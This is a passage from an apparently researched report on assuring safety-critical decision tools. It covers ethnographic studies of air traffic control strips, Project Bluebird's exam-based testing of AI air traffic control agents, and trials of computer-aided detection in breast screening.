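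Other countries were also slow to replace paper strips. Potthast's *Ethnography of a Paper Strip*, written in the late 2000s, notes that every centre controlling Germany's upper airspace except Maastricht still relied on paper. *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020) reports that digital strips had replaced paper in Europe's lower-airspace centres by 2020. It notes that earlier ethnographers had expected this to change working practices radically, and reports similarities as well as changes.

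The touchscreen strips at Swanwick are close to what the Lancaster group recommended, since controllers can still mark and move them. That does not prove that the research influenced the design, because controllers could have asked for the same things. iFACTS was a bigger departure because it removed the strip as an object, along with the rack that a colleague could read from a few feet away. Controllers still record each decision as they make it, because they have to enter their instructions for the software to predict the aircraft's path accurately. The computer therefore now has some of the information about their plans that the old conflict alert lacked.

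The effect on safety is difficult to isolate. According to the 1992 paper, air traffic control had caused no civil collision at the time of the original study, so the number of collisions could not have fallen. An evaluator would have to compare less serious events, such as aircraft flying closer together than the permitted minimum, and adjust for changes in traffic, airspace and onboard collision-avoidance equipment.

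Controllers at Swanwick have now handled some of the world's busiest airspace without paper strips for more than a decade. According to the newsletter's summary of the early research, air traffic control was possible without radar but not without strips. The strips were evidently not indispensable, although the functions that the researchers found in them may be. A fieldworker who can observe only one version of a technology can easily confuse it with the functions it serves.

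### When established practice is unsafe

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia News, in *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers*, that she began studying controllers with a different question: "What makes this system so safe, or is it?" She had written three books about how things go wrong in organisations, and had found a common pattern of early warning signs that people missed, misread or ignored. Air traffic control appeared to be the opposite case, because its staff learn to spot small anomalies and correct them before they grow.

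Vaughan started observing and interviewing at four air traffic control facilities in New England in 2000, and published the results in *Dead Reckoning* (2021). A review quoted by the University of Chicago Press says the book combines fieldwork with forty years of history, including the controllers' strike of 1981 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vaughan argues that controllers absorb the rules so thoroughly that they can follow them almost without thinking, which lets them concentrate on situations the rules did not anticipate, such as a pilot doing something unexpected. She also found that groups who worked the same shifts developed their own ways of using the equipment, and Procter and Rouncefield later found the same in Britain.

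This supports the Lancaster group's respect for established practice, but Vaughan's best-known earlier book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), gives a strong reason to be wary of it. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found for the first time that hot gas had damaged a ring. They analysed the damage, concluded that there was enough margin for safety and carried on. As more damage appeared on later flights, they widened their idea of acceptable damage. In January 1986, after 24 successful missions, a seal failed on a cold morning and the seven people aboard *Challenger* died. Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the engineers and managers were mostly following their organisation's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable to colleagues at the time.

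An ethnomethodologist at those meetings could have described accurately how the engineers came to treat a damaged ring as an acceptable risk, but would not have judged whether they were right. Garfinkel and his colleague Harvey Sacks made this a principle in 1970. They called it "ethnomethodological indifference", meaning that the researcher describes people's methods without judging whether they are adequate or successful. This is sensible for a sociologist who wants to understand a practice before criticising it, but an assurer has to make the judgement, because a practice can satisfy everyone involved and still be dangerous.

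Dismissing conflict warnings carries the same risk. Suppose that one in every 1,000 warnings of a certain kind is genuine. A controller who has seen 200 of them has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never having seen a genuine one, and could sincerely report that they are always spurious. Thirty controllers with the same experience would have seen 6,000 between them, and the chance that none was genuine is only about one in 400. But the others would learn of a genuine warning only if whoever saw it recognised it and told them.

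The Lancaster researchers were less indifferent than the principle requires. They made a judgement about safety when they defended placing strips by hand because they thought it caught errors. A fieldworker can also look for signs of drift by asking when a practice began, what it replaced and what would make staff abandon it. Vaughan's use of history helps here, because someone who observes a control room for three months sees only the current standard and may not learn that it was once stricter.

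None of this would have shown that the shuttle's seals were about to fail in the cold. That required engineering tests. Likewise, an assurer needs incident records or simulator trials to find out whether controllers are right to dismiss a given kind of warning.

### Time, rare events and other control rooms

Fieldwork also takes time. The Lancaster researchers expected a typical study to take several months, and acknowledged that developers usually have to finish the whole specification sooner. One proposal at the time was to use quicker methods to find the problem areas, then study only those in depth. Sommerville and colleagues objected that the quicker methods would probably miss exactly the areas where ethnography is useful.

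Hughes and other colleagues later suggested forms of study that take less time, such as reusing earlier studies, making short visits, or taking a nearly finished design into the workplace for what EPIC, in *Advancing the Value of Ethnography*, calls a "sanity check". A few months of study is not much for an air traffic system that takes years to build and may stay in use for decades. That time is harder to justify for a product whose developer replaces the model every few months, where a short visit after each significant change may be the best anyone can do.

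Even longer fieldwork can miss rare events. The Lancaster team never observed an accident, a terrorist incident or even the onset of very severe weather, all conditions an assurer particularly wants to know about. The researchers suggested combining observation with invented scenarios. A simulator can present these scenarios, and fieldwork can make them more realistic by identifying what workers would normally be doing when the trouble began.

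Findings from one control room may not apply to others either. The controllers in the Lancaster study were unusually uniform, since all were highly trained and did closely related jobs in one room. For *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay later spent four months with a team of controllers in Paris and then compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. She concluded that nobody yet knew enough to simply get rid of paper strips. In the United States, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, made what they called the first quantitative observations of strip use during live operations. They found that controllers used strips in much the same way in a variety of situations, but that some uses varied with altitude, staffing and how the team cooperated.

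These results suggest that only some findings will carry over to other settings. Shifts can differ even within one building, so observing a single shift is risky. An assurer can treat a finding from elsewhere as a hypothesis and check it locally if the safety argument depends on it.

### What to ask of a field study

Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who has worked closely with ethnographers, argues in *Implications for Design* (2006) that technologists often ask the wrong thing of them. By the mid-2000s, papers reporting fieldwork in human–computer interaction usually ended with a section called "Implications for Design", and reviewers tended to mark down papers without one. Dourish considers this a bad test of a study's value because it treats the ethnographer as a collector of facts and overlooks the analysis that gives the facts their meaning. It also lets designers decide what counts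 as useful, in a field where engineers already have most of the money.

Anderson had earlier argued more bluntly, in *Representations and Requirements*, that designers had mistaken ethnography for a way of gathering data, and did not need ethnography for that. Button and Dourish (1996), in *Technomethodology*, added that ethnomethodologists' concern with the details of a practice causes serious problems when someone tries to design around those details. A new tool changes the work, so the details that guided its design may no longer be there once people start using it.

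Dourish's warning is a good reason not to ask a field study for a list of features. The most important finding might be that the proposed tool is unnecessary, or that the fault lies in a procedure, and a list of features would leave out both. But an assurer eventually has to accept or refuse a system, so the study has to bear on that decision. It is better to ask what the study implies for the safety argument. If a developer claims that an assistant independently checks every flight, and the fieldworker has watched assistants let most of them through unchecked at busy times, the developer has to change either the claim or the system.

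Whoever commissions the work should also ask what the researchers will do, because, as Dourish's follow-up paper, *Responsibilities and Implications* (2007), points out, very different kinds of investigation are called ethnography. Two days of interviews and six months in an operations room do not provide equivalent evidence.

### Ethnomethodology and AI research

AI researchers and ethnomethodologists often use the same words for different things. Reeves (2022), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of "learning" and "recognition". Engineers give these everyday words technical meanings, and people then apply the everyday meanings to the machines. Some ethnomethodologists think the claim that software understands language rests on a confusion about what "understand" means, which better software could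 not fix. Groups that disagree about what such words mean may be unable to use each other's findings.

Reeves, a computer scientist, also draws on ethnomethodology's experience in human–computer interaction. Textbooks turned Suchman's study of the photocopier into "situated action theory" and presented it alongside the theories the study had challenged. He expects AI researchers to treat ethnomethodology similarly, as one more method for studying users, and to set the agenda because they have more money. He considers several roles ethnomethodologists could take, including providing studies as a service, criticising AI's concepts, and learning the technical work well enough to study it from the inside.

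The conceptual dispute probably matters less for decision support than for AI in general. A fieldworker can record what controllers do when a warning appears without deciding whether the software is intelligent. The dispute could matter more when regulators describe systems as members of a team, as EASA does at Level 2. A human assistant who props up a strip knows that the controller will expect a reason, and the word "teaming" may lead an assessor to assume that the software can give one too.

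Reeves's worry about who sets the agenda matters more in practice, because a tool's developer will often pay for the fieldwork. An operating organisation or a regulator could commission it instead.

Existing studies of AI offer little that an assurer can use. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 ethnomethodological and conversation-analytic studies of how people interact with AI, published between 1994 and 2022. Robots featured in 27 of them, voice interfaces in 13 and on-screen virtual characters in nine. Many took place in museums, shopping centres, homes or laboratories, and none in a control room or radiology department. Only 11 used recordings of encounters that would have happened without the researchers.

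The review somewhat understates the existing research. The reviewers counted technology as AI if it was presented in a role that people normally fill, such as a tutor or a driver, so a warning on a radar display would probably not have qualified. They also stopped searching in December 2022, just as chatbots based on large language models were becoming popular.

A few of the studies come closer to safety-critical work. In one, a virtual character asked patients at a memory clinic a fixed series of recorded questions. This rigidity was useful because asking every patient the same questions in the same way could make their answers easier to compare.

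Mlynář and colleagues describe two other studies, both of automated vehicles, with contrasting results. In the first, drivers using an autopilot learned which situations it handled badly and took over when they saw one coming, much as controllers learn which warnings to doubt. The second followed a driverless shuttle bus in Sweden that braked hard when other vehicles overtook it. A sign on the back asked drivers to keep their distance, but after nine months of sharing the roads with the bus, drivers were still causing it to brake.

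## Testing the system against the standards of the trade

NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents for air traffic control in a research programme called Project Bluebird. They put the agents through part of the course that NATS uses to train human controllers, and college instructors marked the results. This is more demanding than the obvious test, which is to run a system on simulated traffic and count how often it lets aircraft get too close.

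An agent in this sense is software that chooses the instructions, or clearances, for aircraft. No tool in a British control room does this today. iFACTS lets a controller try out a clearance before issuing it, but it never suggests one. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the project is trying to build an agent that could control traffic by itself, to find out how far the technology can go. The project's engineers expect decision support to come sooner.

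### From a trainees' course to a test for software

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe Machine Basic Training, a test they adapted from "Area Basic", a five-month course for new NATS trainees. Trainees attend classes and work through about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway. In the exercises, they speak by radio to someone playing the pilots and record their instructions on paper strips. Instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination (making and keeping agreements with neighbouring sectors), communication, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

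UK Regulation 2015/340 sets out what trainees on the course must learn, and a Civil Aviation Authority document groups those requirements by type of control and adds detail. An internal NATS index records how the college teaches and assesses each requirement. It lists 39 objectives, such as "Appreciate relative velocity between aircraft", that instructors assess through practical exercises. The project left out the written and oral exams, which test other subjects such as aviation law.

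Over a year, the project held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors. They turned the practical objectives into more detailed descriptions of behaviour and decided which of these an agent should have to meet. They tried to keep the scope broad, but dropped objectives that would complicate the engineering and were not part of the core job of directing aircraft and keeping them apart. The result resembles the chain from "human oversight" to a simulator test, except that it ends with an instructor's judgement instead of a number.

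Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the three 30-minute exam exercises stay hidden. An instructor who knows what is out of scope watches the agent and writes a report on each exercise, grading each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor examines every grade below "fully achieved" and will usually forgive a small isolated error but not a repeated one. To pass, an agent must be rated satisfactory in every competency.

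### Whether instructors agree

This kind of test is useful only if different instructors reach similar judgements. To check this, the project's researchers replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors scored each one independently. Carvell and colleagues report an average Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the same runs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if one instructor ranks four runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, rho is 0.8. Kendall's W measures agreement among all the instructors at once. It is the variance of the runs' total ranks divided by the largest variance possible, so it ranges from 0 to 1. W is higher when the instructors agree, because the same runs then get the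 top ranks each time and the totals are further apart.

The two figures are one piece of evidence. When m instructors rank the same runs, the average rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so with seven instructors a W of 0.64 implies an average rho of 0.58.

Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, but "moderate" seems fairer for a rho of 0.59. The instructors broadly agreed on which runs were better, with plenty of exceptions. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so it was not due to chance. They also found no appreciable difference in consistency between the scores for trainees and the scores for agents. This matters more than the exact figure, because the instructors might have turned out to have no settled way of judging software.

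Rank statistics cannot detect an instructor who is consistently harsher than the others. The researchers also calculated an intraclass correlation, which can account for this, and report that the result was similar. They did not test whether different assessors would reach the same final verdict from the same reports. Agreement also does not prove that the instructors are right, because people who teach at the same college can overlook the same things, much as the shuttle engineers did.

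The exam also depends on the project's simulator. If aircraft flew differently there than in the college's own simulator, a conflict that instructors had designed into an exercise might disappear. The project therefore fed the clearances from logs of trainees' runs into its simulator and compared the flight paths. Instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, half the minimum separation, were unlikely to change the conflicts. In the three exam exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and staff checked the others by hand.

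This is good evidence that the exam is the one the college intended. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of how closely the simulator matches real traffic, using a structured argument about the simulator alone.

### How the agents did

The project has tested two agents with the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, discussing practice runs with instructors and studying training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, and repeatedly adjusts these to find efficient routes that meet its requirements for safety and for leaving the sector. Neither agent learned its behaviour from data, so their results are not direct evidence about machine learning.

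| Agent and exam date | Rated satisfactory in | Rated unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint that every plan had to meet. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two sectors above. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans were short-term and did not always consider the bigger picture. Its developers changed the rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level.

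The written reports clearly helped, since the developers could not have learned what to change from a grade alone. But some of the improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk was probably retested on the same traffic after its developers had read detailed criticism of the first attempt. New exercises for each attempt would avoid this problem.

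### What it means to ensure separation

The minimum separation in the exam is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The assessor wrote of Falcon, "There were no losses of separation in any of the exercises," but still failed it on safety. For Hawk, the assessor also recorded that separation was maintained throughout, but listed one unsafe clearance and "six examples of failures to ensure separation".

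At the college, ensuring separation means giving clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller never gives another instruction. Suppose aircraft A is cruising east at 31,000 feet. Aircraft B is flying north at 25,000 feet and wants to climb to 35,000, and in four minutes both will reach the point where their paths cross. An agent predicts that B will climb at 2,000 feet a minute, which would put it at 33,000 feet by then, comfortably above A. The agent clears B to climb to 35,000 feet. B climbs as predicted, and the count of violations stays at zero.

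But B's height at the crossing is 25,000 + 4r feet, where r is its rate of climb in feet per minute. If r is between 1,250 and 1,750, the aircraft cross less than 1,000 feet apart, and at 1,500 they arrive at the same place at the same height. The agent's prediction would have to be wrong by only 500 feet a minute, which is quite plausible. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with a week of real traffic for descending Boeing 737-800s. The industry's standard model was wrong about the rate of descent by an average of 1,009 feet a minute, and the project's improved model by 566, though descents are harder to predict than climbs.

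A controller who ensures separation would clear B to 30,000 feet and wait until the two aircraft had passed each other before clearing B higher. However fast or slowly B climbs, it stays at least 1,000 feet below A. If B's radio fails, it levels off at 30,000 feet and passes safely. B burns a little more fuel, and the controller gives an extra instruction.

Both versions of the flight have the same violation count because the count includes only what happened on one occasion, while the assessor was judging what could have happened under the clearances in force at the time. The order of instructions can also matter. The unsafe clearance in Hawk's report involved "retrospective headings", which presumably means that Hawk cleared an aircraft to change height before issuing the turns that made this safe, so safety briefly depended on the radio working.

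Zero violations in three half-hour exercises is also weak statistical evidence. An agent that caused violations at random, at an average rate of two an hour, would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of causing none in 90 minutes. An assurer can learn much more from seven faults of technique in the same period.

### Whether software can measure the same thing

Pepper and colleagues argue that automated methods alone are not enough because they cannot capture the situational judgements of trained controllers. The safety verdicts support this only in part, because engineers can write a test for much of what "ensured" means once somebody has explained it. In the example, they could simulate the climb at hundreds of different rates and count how many led to a violation.

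Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, already does something similar before it acts. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard is designed to simulate each plan with different winds and slow pilot responses. It also checks what would happen if aircraft lost contact for 15 minutes and continued under their last clearances. It rejects any plan that fails a check. Kent and colleagues had tested it only in simplified scenarios, on a future type of airspace with fixed parallel lanes, and had not yet fully evaluated it.

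So the instructors were most useful for showing which number to calculate. Somebody still has to judge how slow a climb, or how long a radio failure, an agent must allow for, because a controller who prepared for every conceivable event would let hardly any aircraft take off.

Controllers can also object to too much caution. In a preliminary study reported in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers commented aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. Hawk treated two aircraft as a potential conflict because the one behind was catching up at 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers considered that speed "basically nothing". They were also baffled that Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. The researchers concluded that an agent can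 be safe and transparent and still not be trusted if its work falls short of what controllers regard as good controlling.

It is harder to say how much weight an assurer should give this second kind of complaint. Over-controlling is a real problem, because needless instructions take up radio time and pilots' attention. But Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because it looked for highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches. Those techniques suit people, who have limited attention and need to anticipate what colleagues will do. An agent that works alongside people probably needs to use them too. Where an agent doesn't, an unfamiliar solution could be perfectly safe, and instructors who grade by resemblance to their own methods could mark down an improvement.

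### Agents that learn

Pepper and colleagues counted five mature agents at the start of 2026, at least one of which learns by trial and error, but they reported exam results only for Hawk and Falcon. Procter and colleagues were still using the same two in November. The available evidence on the learning agent comes from much simpler tests.

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained agents to steer two aircraft at the same height through an artificial sector. They criticise an earlier system for penalising only losses of separation, because this allows solutions controllers would consider extremely unsafe. Their own penalty grows as the predicted distance between the aircraft shrinks, even when they are still far apart. In 100 half-hour test runs, an agent that could choose from five basic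 actions lost separation once, while a version with 37 actions did so nine times.

The better agent also averaged 81 instructions per run, nearly three a minute for only two aircraft. An instructor would almost certainly object, because controllers aim to reduce the number of instructions they give. These results come from training on a fixed budget, and later agents may well do better. But losing separation once in 100 runs with two aircraft falls far short of the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed to meet.

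Other developers rely entirely on counts. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports how often language models that steer small drones caused near mid-air collisions, and how many of their flights finished without one. Fine-tuning improved the results, but these figures don't show whether a model ensured separation or the drones just happened to stay apart.

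Outside developers can now try their own methods in Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, a public version of the simulator that the project is using for a competition between AI agents. Its companion package, *Bluebird Gymnasium*, provides five sectors for training agents that learn. If many people enter, instructors could hardly watch every run, so the organisers will probably need automatic scores, and entrants' agents will then learn to do well on whatever the organisers choose to measure.

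### What the exam leaves out

The workshops left communication and human factors almost entirely out of scope. An agent sends text commands in a fixed format and does not have to speak clearly or check that a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. The simulator also lets it send several instructions at once, which is impossible on a shared radio frequency.

Field studies treat such activities, including the handling of strips, as part of controlling. In Machine Basic Training the simulator updates the strips automatically and the agent does not have to show conflicts on them, so a colleague cannot learn the agent's intentions by watching it handle the strips. The coordination grade is also narrower than its name suggests, because the project fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. An agent can earn "satisfactory" by delivering aircraft as arranged, without negotiating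 a change with another controller.

These omissions are reasonable at an early stage. Carvell and colleagues list each one, and they plan to work out what human factors should mean for a machine. But the workshops excluded items partly because including them would make agents harder to build, which doesn't indicate how much those items matter for safety. An assurer who reads "satisfactory" should also read the list of exclusions.

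A deeper problem with using a human exam for software is that the exam relies on what the college already knows about people. That knowledge lets the college learn a great deal from 90 minutes of a trainee's work. A trainee who handles a crossing conflict at 30,000 feet will recognise the same problem at 31,000. Trainees can also ask for help when confused, and would probably become suspicious if every aircraft on the display stopped moving. Examiners don't need to test every candidate for these abilities, but software may lack any of them. One badly chosen threshold in a rule can make software behave differently in two situations that look identical to a person.

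It is also unclear what some of the criteria mean when applied to software. The behaviours in scope include "Maintains focus despite varying traffic levels", which makes sense for a trainee who can get tired. They also include taking responsibility for one's own performance. An instructor can see whether Hawk corrects an error, but Hawk cannot answer to a supervisor for making it.

As a precedent for using professional standards, Carvell and colleagues cite studies in which language models passed American medical and law exams. Those exams have the same limitation. The people who pass them have usually spent years in education, and most new doctors then work under supervision. Area Basic is likewise only the first stage of a controller's training, before more advanced courses. An agent that passed would show that it could handle some of the basics in a simulator.

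A college can also check whether people's exam results predict their later performance. NATS now uses the Bluebird simulator to assess applicants for controller training, and expects to learn more about how well this assessment works as the first group goes through the college and into operational jobs. There is no comparable record for agents, because none has passed the exam and gone on to control real traffic.

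Testers can examine software thousands of times, which is an advantage it has over a human exam candidate. Pepper and colleagues report that their simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so 90 minutes of traffic takes under two minutes. It would make sense for instructors to identify faults such as the unsafe climb, and for automated tests to then check for each kind of fault across many variations. Rare emergencies need particular attention. When Pepper and colleagues wrote, staff still had to set up events such as radio failures by hand.

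### Practitioners' judgement without ethnomethodology

Machine Basic Training is an engineering study that relies on practitioners' judgement, not an ethnomethodological study. Carvell and colleagues used the instructors' grades as measurements and checked their reliability. Ethnomethodologists would have studied the grading itself, perhaps by recording what instructors looked at when they decided that an agent had not ensured separation, and how the assessor settled a borderline case. Procter and colleagues come closer in their later study, which draws on Garfinkel's idea of shared methods, but they too asked controllers to comment on simulations rather than observing them at work.

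The exam still supports part of the ethnomethodologists' case. The written objectives already required clearances that "ensure separation is maintained". Engineers could have read that phrase and gone on counting violations, but instructors knew what it required in a particular traffic situation. Finding this out did not take months of fieldwork, because the college had a name for the standard and employed people to teach it. Fieldwork has more to add where a practice is neither named nor taught, such as how colleagues read one another's strips.

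The organisations that designed the exam also developed the agents, and NATS employs the instructors. They failed their own agents, which is reassuring, but a regulator would want independent assessors before relying on a pass.

Even then, the exam would cover only an agent working alone. A decision-support tool would propose a clearance to a controller who is busy with other aircraft and may accept it without checking, or spend so long checking that it is too late to issue.

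## Testing people and tool together: breast screening

The best evidence on how trained people handle a fallible tool comes from breast screening, where researchers have compared mammogram readers with and without computer help since the 1990s. A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how well people perform with it. In a British trial, a tool that correctly marked 45 of 60 cancers made no significant difference to readers' average performance. In a follow-up experiment, readers with the tool recognised fewer cancers than readers without it.

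### How two people read a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In the UK programme, two readers usually examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Most readers are radiologists, though some are radiographers with extra training. Hartswood and Procter (2000) report in *Computer-Aided Mammography* that a reader read 50 to 150 cases in a session. At that time, the programme recalled 6.4% of women after their first screening and 3.0% after later ones.

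The signs of cancer include tiny specks of calcium, bright patches with blurred or spiky edges, and differences between the left and right breasts. Most have harmless lookalikes, such as calcified arteries or a dusting of talcum powder. To tell them apart, readers compare the two views of each breast, use a magnifying glass and measure features with their fingers. Procter and colleagues call this example of professional vision "undressing" a feature, which means picking it apart until the reader can say what it is.

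The first reader records a decision on a form and may add a brief comment. On one form, the first radiologist wrote only "new", and the second attributed the feature to hormone replacement therapy. These comments make sense to a colleague who knows the work. In *Performance management in breast screening*, Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002) found that readers had developed practices of this kind that helped keep their performance within acceptable levels.

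"Double reading" also meant different things at different centres. Hartswood and Procter studied six Scottish and English centres over six months. One had recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, but the numbers became unmanageable, so it brought in a third reader to settle disagreements. Another gave up discussing disagreements because readers insisted on their own decisions. A third centre double-read only about half its cases, and was the only one where the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion. Anyone who tests a tool against "standard double reading" therefore has to specify which kind.

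### Prompts without reasons

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may be abnormal. Its designers meant these marks, called prompts, only to draw attention to features a reader might overlook. The reader was supposed to ignore whether the software had prompted a feature when judging whether it was cancer.

Hartswood and Procter helped to develop one such system, a prototype called PROMAM. The team's best-known observations concern another tool, which Procter and colleagues also describe as a prototype. But Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) identify it as the R2 ImageChecker M1000, a commercial product that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved in 1998. The ethnographers wrote that paper, *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, with a group of experimenters at City University in London.

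The ethnographers watched and filmed readers for about a month in total, in a clinical trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. ImageChecker gave no reasons for its prompts, so readers supplied their own. One reader looked at a row of prompts and decided they were all on "innocent things". Another, who had seen the tool mark flaws along the edge of the film before, dismissed a prompt there as one more flaw. *'Repairing' the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) calls this work repair. The reader had to turn a bare mark into something that a colleague could accept as a finding or a reasonable dismissal.

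Readers built up what the team called a "biography" of the tool, a set of beliefs about what it would and would not mark. They often said they had expected a prompt before they saw it. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2020), in *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI*, acknowledge that the readers' own explanations could be unreliable and misleading.

Readers also used prompts in ways the designers had not intended. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but decided she would probably recall the woman. Others treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that a case was normal. Fieldwork could show that experienced readers used prompts in these ways, but not how often this led them to the wrong decision.

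### What the prompts did to readers' decisions

In the clinical trial, led by Paul Taylor at University College London, 50 readers examined 180 sets of mammograms. Thirty were consultant radiologists, 15 were radiographers and five were breast clinicians. Sixty of the cases were cancers, including 20 that the screening programme had originally missed. Everyone read every case twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Taylor's team found no significant change in sensitivity, the proportion of cancers that readers recalled, or in specificity, the proportion of normal cases that they did not recall.

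Alberdi, Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton then looked beneath the averages. Strigini and Povyakalo came from reliability engineering, where it is well known that a backup is of little use if it fails at the same time as the main system. Without prompts, readers were wrong in 741 of 2,994 decisions about cancers, or 24.7%. The tool failed to mark 25% of the cancers correctly. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, reader and tool would both miss only about 6% (0.247 × 0.25). The general formula is

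P(both miss) = P(reader misses) × P(tool misses, given that the reader misses)

The second term was much higher than 25%. Of the readers' 741 mistakes, 427 (58%) were on cancers that the tool had also failed to mark correctly. Readers who acted perfectly on every correct prompt, and were never misled by a wrong one, would still have missed 14% of the cancers. An accuracy figure for the tool alone does not measure this overlap.

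Readers did not come close to that ideal. According to the counts that Alberdi and colleagues report, prompts were associated with 220 corrected mistakes on cancers and 202 new ones:

| Cancers in the trial | Wrong without prompts, right with them | Right without prompts, wrong with them |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the tool | 147 | 113 |
| Not correctly marked | 73 | 89 |

Alberdi and colleagues concluded that the tool helped in some cases and harmed in others, and that these effects cancelled out. Some decisions would have changed anyway, because radiologists do not always make the same decision twice, and nobody read the cases a third time to measure how often this happens. But decisions more often improved when the tool was right and worsened when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027), although the test treated decisions by the same reader, or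 about the same cancer, as independent.

The overall effect depends on the mix of cases. Let a be the share of cancers that the tool marks correctly, g the net gain in sensitivity on those cancers, and h the net loss on the others. Then

change in sensitivity = a × g − (1 − a) × h

The table implies that g was about 1.5 percentage points and h about 2.1. With a at 0.75, the overall gain is 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero in the trial. If g and h stayed the same, the tool would do more harm than good if it marked fewer than about 59% of the cancers. These estimates are very rough, but they explain why a result from one set of mammograms may not hold for another.

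In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had already tested readers on a much harder mix of cases. Of the 60 cases, 30 were cancers, and the tool had correctly marked only ten of those. Twenty readers from the original trial saw the cases with prompts, and their sensitivity was 52%. This was so low that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without prompts, who achieved 68%. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, the figures were 61% and 73%.

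The percentages of correct decisions, before the researchers removed the six doubtful cancers, were:

| Type of case | With prompts (20 readers) | Without prompts (19 other readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The second group, reading without prompts, recalled more cases of every type, including normal cases and cancers that the tool had marked correctly. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. Some of the gap may therefore exist only because the second group was readier to recall cases in general. In four of the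 five rows, the odds of recall were between 1.7 and 2.1 times as high without prompts. For cancers with no marks they were 3.2 times as high, so a missing prompt does seem to have had an effect of its own.

There are two likely explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no prompts, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence of careless searching in their studies, although they could not rule it out, and the ethnographers had seen readers take missing prompts as reassurance. That habit was reasonable with a tool that usually marked around 90% of cancers. In this experiment the tool missed more, so the habit misled readers, and not all of them noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before,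 and five had found its prompts more useful.

A later analysis of the original trial suggested that prompts made the most skilled readers worse at detecting harder cancers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) scored each reader's skill as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one. With prompts, the 44 lower-scoring readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six highest-scoring readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

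The second figure is based on about 90 pairs of decisions, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after looking at the results. They also picked the top six readers by their unaided scores, which probably included some good luck, so these readers were likely to score lower with prompts even if the prompts had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this did not significantly affect their results, because skill and sensitivity were only weakly related. But the six had done clearly better than the others on the hard cancers without prompts, so the argument doesn't settle the matter. The finding is a good reason to test skilled readers separately in future, but not enough to conclude that CAD harms them.

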